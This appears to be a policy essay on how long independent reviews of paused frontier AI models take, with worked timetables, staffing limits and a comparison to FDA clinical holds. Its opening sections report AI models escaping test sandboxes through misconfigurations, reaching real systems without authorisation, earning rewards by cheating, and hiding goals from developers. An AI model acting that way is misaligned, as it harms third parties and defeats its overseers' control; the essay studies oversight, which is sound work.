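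Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models on 23 July, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had given them internet access. On 31 August the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the tests had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal cyber tests.

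Most of the repairs improved containment. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and ran automated checks over records of recent tests. The checks found several faulty configurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

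Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Before testing, they should let the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task can be solved. During testing, they should monitor the model continuously. These precautions make testing safer but lengthen preparation, and an evaluator who hadn't taken them before an alarm would have to take them during the review.

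Anthropic was still working out why the models behaved as they did. It suspected that they explained away signs that the internet was real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, but it didn't know how far they had understood that they were on the real internet. An independent review by METR was still at the planning stage, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic made changes without waiting for it.

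Anthropic had a reason to restart the outside cyber tests early. These tests help a developer learn whether a model is dangerous, so a long halt would have delayed the evidence needed to judge the next model. The case for restarting reinforcement learning early is weaker, because that training makes models more capable.

Anthropic paused the higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier. Restarting in stages let low-risk work continue during the slower checks, although outsiders could not judge how Anthropic decided which work was low-risk.

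In mid-August, during the dispute over how to respond to the summer's incidents, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop. The contrast looks smaller now that Anthropic has disclosed that it also paused training in riskier environments. Both companies stopped part of their training, though they described their overall responses differently.

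Anthropic's repairs in the spring give a better idea of how long such work takes without an emergency. In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month while staff rebuilt the system that ran them. They flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. Reviewers of a provisional pause could make the same mistake if they could lift it just by declaring the alarm false.

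### Repairs and capabilities

The halts ended quickly mainly because most of them were about fixable faults. If a model reached the internet through a bad setting, staff can correct the setting and test it. Removing a model's skill at breaking into computers takes further training, and a developer will rarely want to do that. Astra kept its skill, and OpenAI restricted who could use it.

So a halt can end without a full assessment if reviewers assume the worst about the model and judge only whether the safeguards are strong enough. They don't have to prove that the model lacks an ability, but safety then depends more on the safeguards, whose record isn't encouraging. OpenAI's July repair failed within a week, and after the August repairs a model got out again through a different fault.

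In every case except Fable 5, the company losing money from the halt also decided when to end it. Apart from CAISI's unpublished tests of a classifier, no outsider had to confirm that the repairs worked before a halt ended. Officials reviewing a model would probably want that confirmation, and getting it would add to the 11 days to six weeks that these companies took.

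## A worked timetable for reviewing a provisional pause

The companies that ended their own halts in 2026 already had the models, staff and computers they needed. Outside reviewers may have to arrange all of this first, so the fourth dispute about deadlines is over how much of this work they can do before anyone raises an alarm. A simple timetable gives a rough answer.

Every input in it is an assumption. Reviewers need 3 days to get secure access to the paused model. They test it in three rounds, and after each round they spend 3 days repairing faulty tests and analysing the results. Writing the report takes 4 days. If building new tests takes *b* days and one run of the test suite takes *r* days, the review lasts this many days:

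*T* = 3 + *b* + 3 × (*r* + 3) + 4

The run times come from the earlier example of a 200-task suite, which takes 1.25 days with 100 attempts running at once and 6.25 days with 20.

| | 1.25-day runs | 6.25-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are ready | 19.75 days | 34.75 days |
| New tests take 15 days to build | 34.75 days | 49.75 days |
| Either of these, with a 120-day human study alongside | 127 days | 127 days |

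The first four results are therefore about 20, 35, 35 and 50 days. When a review includes a human study, the study determines the total time, because the report can't be finished without its results, however fast the automated tests are. Even 120 days is optimistic for a laboratory trial on the scale of the Boston one, which took over a year.

The timetable also has staff working every day of the week. If the order arrives on a Monday morning and they work only on weekdays, the 20-day review takes 25 days and the 35-day review takes 38. The slower review is delayed less because more of its weekends fall during test runs.

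There is little to check these figures against. OpenAI's 25 days with Astra fall between the two results for ready tests, though OpenAI had to rebuild a benchmark and didn't need to arrange access. According to miclchen, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, says assessing a substantially novel system often takes at least 20 business days. This estimate supports a month-long review more strongly than the standard's rules on access do.

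None of the totals includes time for officials to decide, so a report on day 20 doesn't guarantee a decision that day. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's order took it offline in June, but that its findings had little influence on the outcome. Rival advisers to the president largely settled the matter.

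### What preparation can save

The slowest automated review takes 30 days longer than the fastest, 15 because of new tests and 15 because of slow runs. Preparation can remove both delays and shorten the rest of the review.

| Preparation | Days saved | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access to the developer's models | Up to 3 | A secure connection that both sides keep in working order |
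| Tests built in advance | 15 | Staff who keep replacing tests that have become too easy |
| Computing reserved for 100 attempts at once instead of 20 | 15 | Capacity on the developer's servers |
| First round of tests done during training | 4.25 to 9.25 | Access to a late checkpoint before the alarm |

A team with all four could finish in 12.5 days. Ten of those days would be spent on repairs, analysis and writing, which more machines would do little to speed up.

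Reserved computing may be the easiest to arrange. A pause on training leaves the developer with idle chips, and the order could require the developer to run the reviewers' tests on some of them. Building tests in advance is harder because nobody knows what the next alarm will be about. Reviewers with excellent cyber tests would still need the extra 15 days if the alarm concerned an ability they had never tried to measure.

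The table leaves out time for contracts and security clearances because it assumes reviewers already have both. Without them, reviewers could not get access in 3 days. If a pause began with a 65-day delay, like the one before OpenAI signed terms with its embedded assessors, even the 20-day review would take about 85 days.

UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was prepared, with its simulated networks already built. It may also have had the model before the announcement, so the work could have taken longer than six days.

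### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants testing during training mainly for safety, because external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", as he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds a practical argument. Tests before release need the final or nearly final model, so each day of testing delays the launch, whereas outsiders can study a training run while it is still going, which needn't delay anything.

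The same reasoning applies to a pause. Evaluators who had tested several checkpoints would have a head start on repairs, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They would also know whether the model's scores had risen gradually or jumped just before the alarm. A sudden jump on a single test would be a reason to check for leaked answers or a faulty grader.

In the simplest version, evaluators send the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Apollo thinks companies could start trying this immediately. Evaluators learn more if they can use the checkpoints directly, because they can follow up on odd results. More intrusive versions would let them inspect training data or read a log of what the developer changed in response to warning signs.

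Secrecy is one obstacle. Some training data is valuable to a rival only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But someone could give away an important algorithm in a sentence, so developers usually protect algorithms with confidentiality agreements. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints.

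The other obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to test a training run properly for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. Evaluators need access to develop the methods, but developers have little reason to grant it until the methods exist. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the practice spreading.

Apollo Research's argument for testing intermediate checkpoints covers only scheming. A scheming model might show its intentions halfway through training and conceal them by the end. Dangerous skills, by contrast, usually grow during training, so the latest checkpoint is normally the best place to look for them. For a pause over cyber or biology skills, testing during training is useful mostly because it saves time.

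Outsiders have begun to get some of this access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. For that work, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Four leading developers have therefore shown that they can give an outsider access without the pressure of a launch date. But The Star reports that the British government's testers don't receive information about how developers train the top models.

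### Too few reviewers

Even a well-prepared office may be busy when an alarm comes. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, a little over one a month since its creation. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, more than three times as many as CAISI, according to Transformer. That would leave the American centre with about 30 people to cover every kind of danger, and a cyber alarm might need most of its cyber specialists at once.

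CAISI's position has since become less stable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre has a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has lost staff and has no permanent leader. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports from a congressional hearing that Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. The White House's science adviser told the same hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry.

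The better-funded institute is under strain too. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, summarising a Financial Times report, says that several UK AISI employees have gone on sick leave because of stress, and lists tight schedules for testing unreleased models as one of the causes. A legal deadline would add to that pressure unless the office also got more staff.

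Some developers would wait much longer if several models triggered a pause at once. Suppose three developers' models do so on the same day and one team reviews them in turn, taking 19.75 days over each. The reviews end on about days 20, 40 and 59, so the third developer waits almost two months for a 20-day review. The team could start testing one model while it analysed another, but this would save only a few days, because each review keeps the team busy for 16 of its 19.75 days.

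With three teams sharing the computing, about 33 attempts could run at once on each model. A run would take 3.75 days, and all three reviews would finish in about 27 days. In this example, a shortage of people delays the reviews far more than a shortage of computing.

Alarms at several companies at once are quite likely, because rival models tend to reach similar abilities around the same time. In June 2026 the US government was already restricting both Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to AI Futures Notes.

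Governments can create a queue of their own if they insist on testing one after another. Two 20-day reviews take 40 days in sequence and 20 side by side. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. It had dropped the request by 11 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the two countries can test at the same time. Testing in sequence does let the second team check the first team's surprising results, but only if it can see those results and the tests behind them.

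### How findings age

While reviewers work on a paused model, other companies keep improving theirs. If time horizons double every four months (another assumption), those of rival models grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/120) in *d* days. That is about 1.2 times in 30 days and 1.7 times in 90. In the 127 days of a review with a human study, they would slightly more than double.

An advance of 1.2 times is too small for current tests to measure reliably. Under METR's usual scoring, estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. The risk that findings will go out of date is therefore a weak objection to a month-long review, though a developer may still lose customers to a rival during that month.

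Some findings remain true over time. If reviewers have watched a model break into a hardened system, it can still do so three months later. Comparisons with other models change, often in the developer's favour. A model that was well ahead of everything on the market in March may be ordinary by July, in which case keeping it switched off protects people less.

When tests find no dangerous ability, that result becomes less reassuring as scaffolding improves, so reviewers who lift a pause might need to repeat the tests later, even if the model hasn't changed.

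This timetable assumes that the developer has stopped work on the model. AI Futures Notes points out that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. At the assumed rate, the best models' time horizons double in four months, so a pause on release alone could leave reviewers reporting on an outdated model.

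### The clock for a clinical hold

American drug regulation seems to offer a ready-made precedent for a review deadline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed clinical investigation or suspend one under way. The FDA must answer a request to lift the hold within 30 calendar days.

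But under FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998), those 30 days start only when the agency has received both the request and the sponsor's complete response to the problems that led to the hold. (The sponsor is usually the drug company.) FDA's procedures also give the agency up to 30 days after imposing a hold to explain its reasons in writing. If a sponsor got that explanation on day 30 and took 60 days to gather its evidence, the agency's deadline to answer would be day 120.

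The FDA also spends its 30 days judging the missing studies after the drug company has done them, whereas reviewers do the testing themselves in the timetable for a paused model. A 30-day limit that starts at the alarm would have to cover access, testing and the decision. One that starts when the developer submits complete evidence would cover little more than reading and checking it. Anyone who cites the FDA's 30 days in support of a month-long pause should say which starting point they mean.

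If the review clock starts only when the company submits a complete response, the company has a good reason to work quickly, but the regulator can gain time by calling the response incomplete. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the FDA had revised its procedures that year to set a time by which sponsors should hear that their response is incomplete. A pause rule modelled on the clinical hold would need a similar limit. Otherwise, a developer might wait 30 days before learning that the clock had never started.

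The FDA also needed time to meet its deadlines consistently. According to its guidance, it committed to answering at least 75% of complete responses within 30 days in fiscal year 1998, and raised the target to 90% in later years. A new AI review body might well miss some early deadlines too, so the rules must specify what happens when it does.

The FDA has two 30-day deadlines with opposite defaults. A new application to test a drug on people takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a hold. After a hold, the trial can resume only once the agency notifies the sponsor that it may. A provisional pause resembles the second case, because someone has already seen a reason for concern. A hold can last a long time, though. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) warns that an application may become inactive if the hold is unresolved for over a year.

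### A review in stages

A single deadline suits these reviews badly because some alarms prove unfounded within a week and others need new experiments. A staged review would have an early check, a main decision and, where necessary, an extension.

In the early check, reviewers examine only whether the original evidence holds up. They repeat the test that caused the alarm, look for leaked answers or a faulty grader, and confirm which checkpoint the alarm concerned. With 3 days for access, a 1.25-day run and 3 days of analysis, they could finish in about a week. If the alarm was a mistake and nothing else looks worrying, they lift the pause. If the result holds up and meets the threshold by itself, they can confirm the pause without waiting for more tests. Otherwise, they continue the review and decide which uses of the model must stay paused in the meantime. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing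 Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)* similarly allows for complete and partial holds.

Reviewers make the main decision after all three rounds, on about day 20 or day 35 if the tests were ready. By then they should be able to say what the model did, how hard they tried to draw out more, and whether the results meet a standard they set before testing began. They can confirm the pause, lift it, or allow limited use under safeguards that someone outside the company has checked.

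If the reviewers still can't decide, they extend the pause, but only to get specific evidence. A general need for more testing wouldn't be enough. The extension order would state which test is missing, why its result could change the decision, who will run it and when the result is due. For example, a new cyber test that takes 15 days to build, 1.25 to run, 3 to analyse and 4 to report would justify an extension of about 23 days. A human study would justify a much longer one.

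Reviewing in stages has drawbacks. Each decision takes staff away from testing, and an early all-clear might lead everyone to relax before the slower tests have started. Reviewers could also keep adding requests. The FDA can continue a hold because of new deficiencies it finds in the sponsor's response, so a company that fixes everything on the first list may receive a second. A pause rule could limit this by allowing a further extension only for evidence that reviewers had no reason to request earlier. Reviewers would then have to think hard about the first list, which is difficult in the first week of a review.
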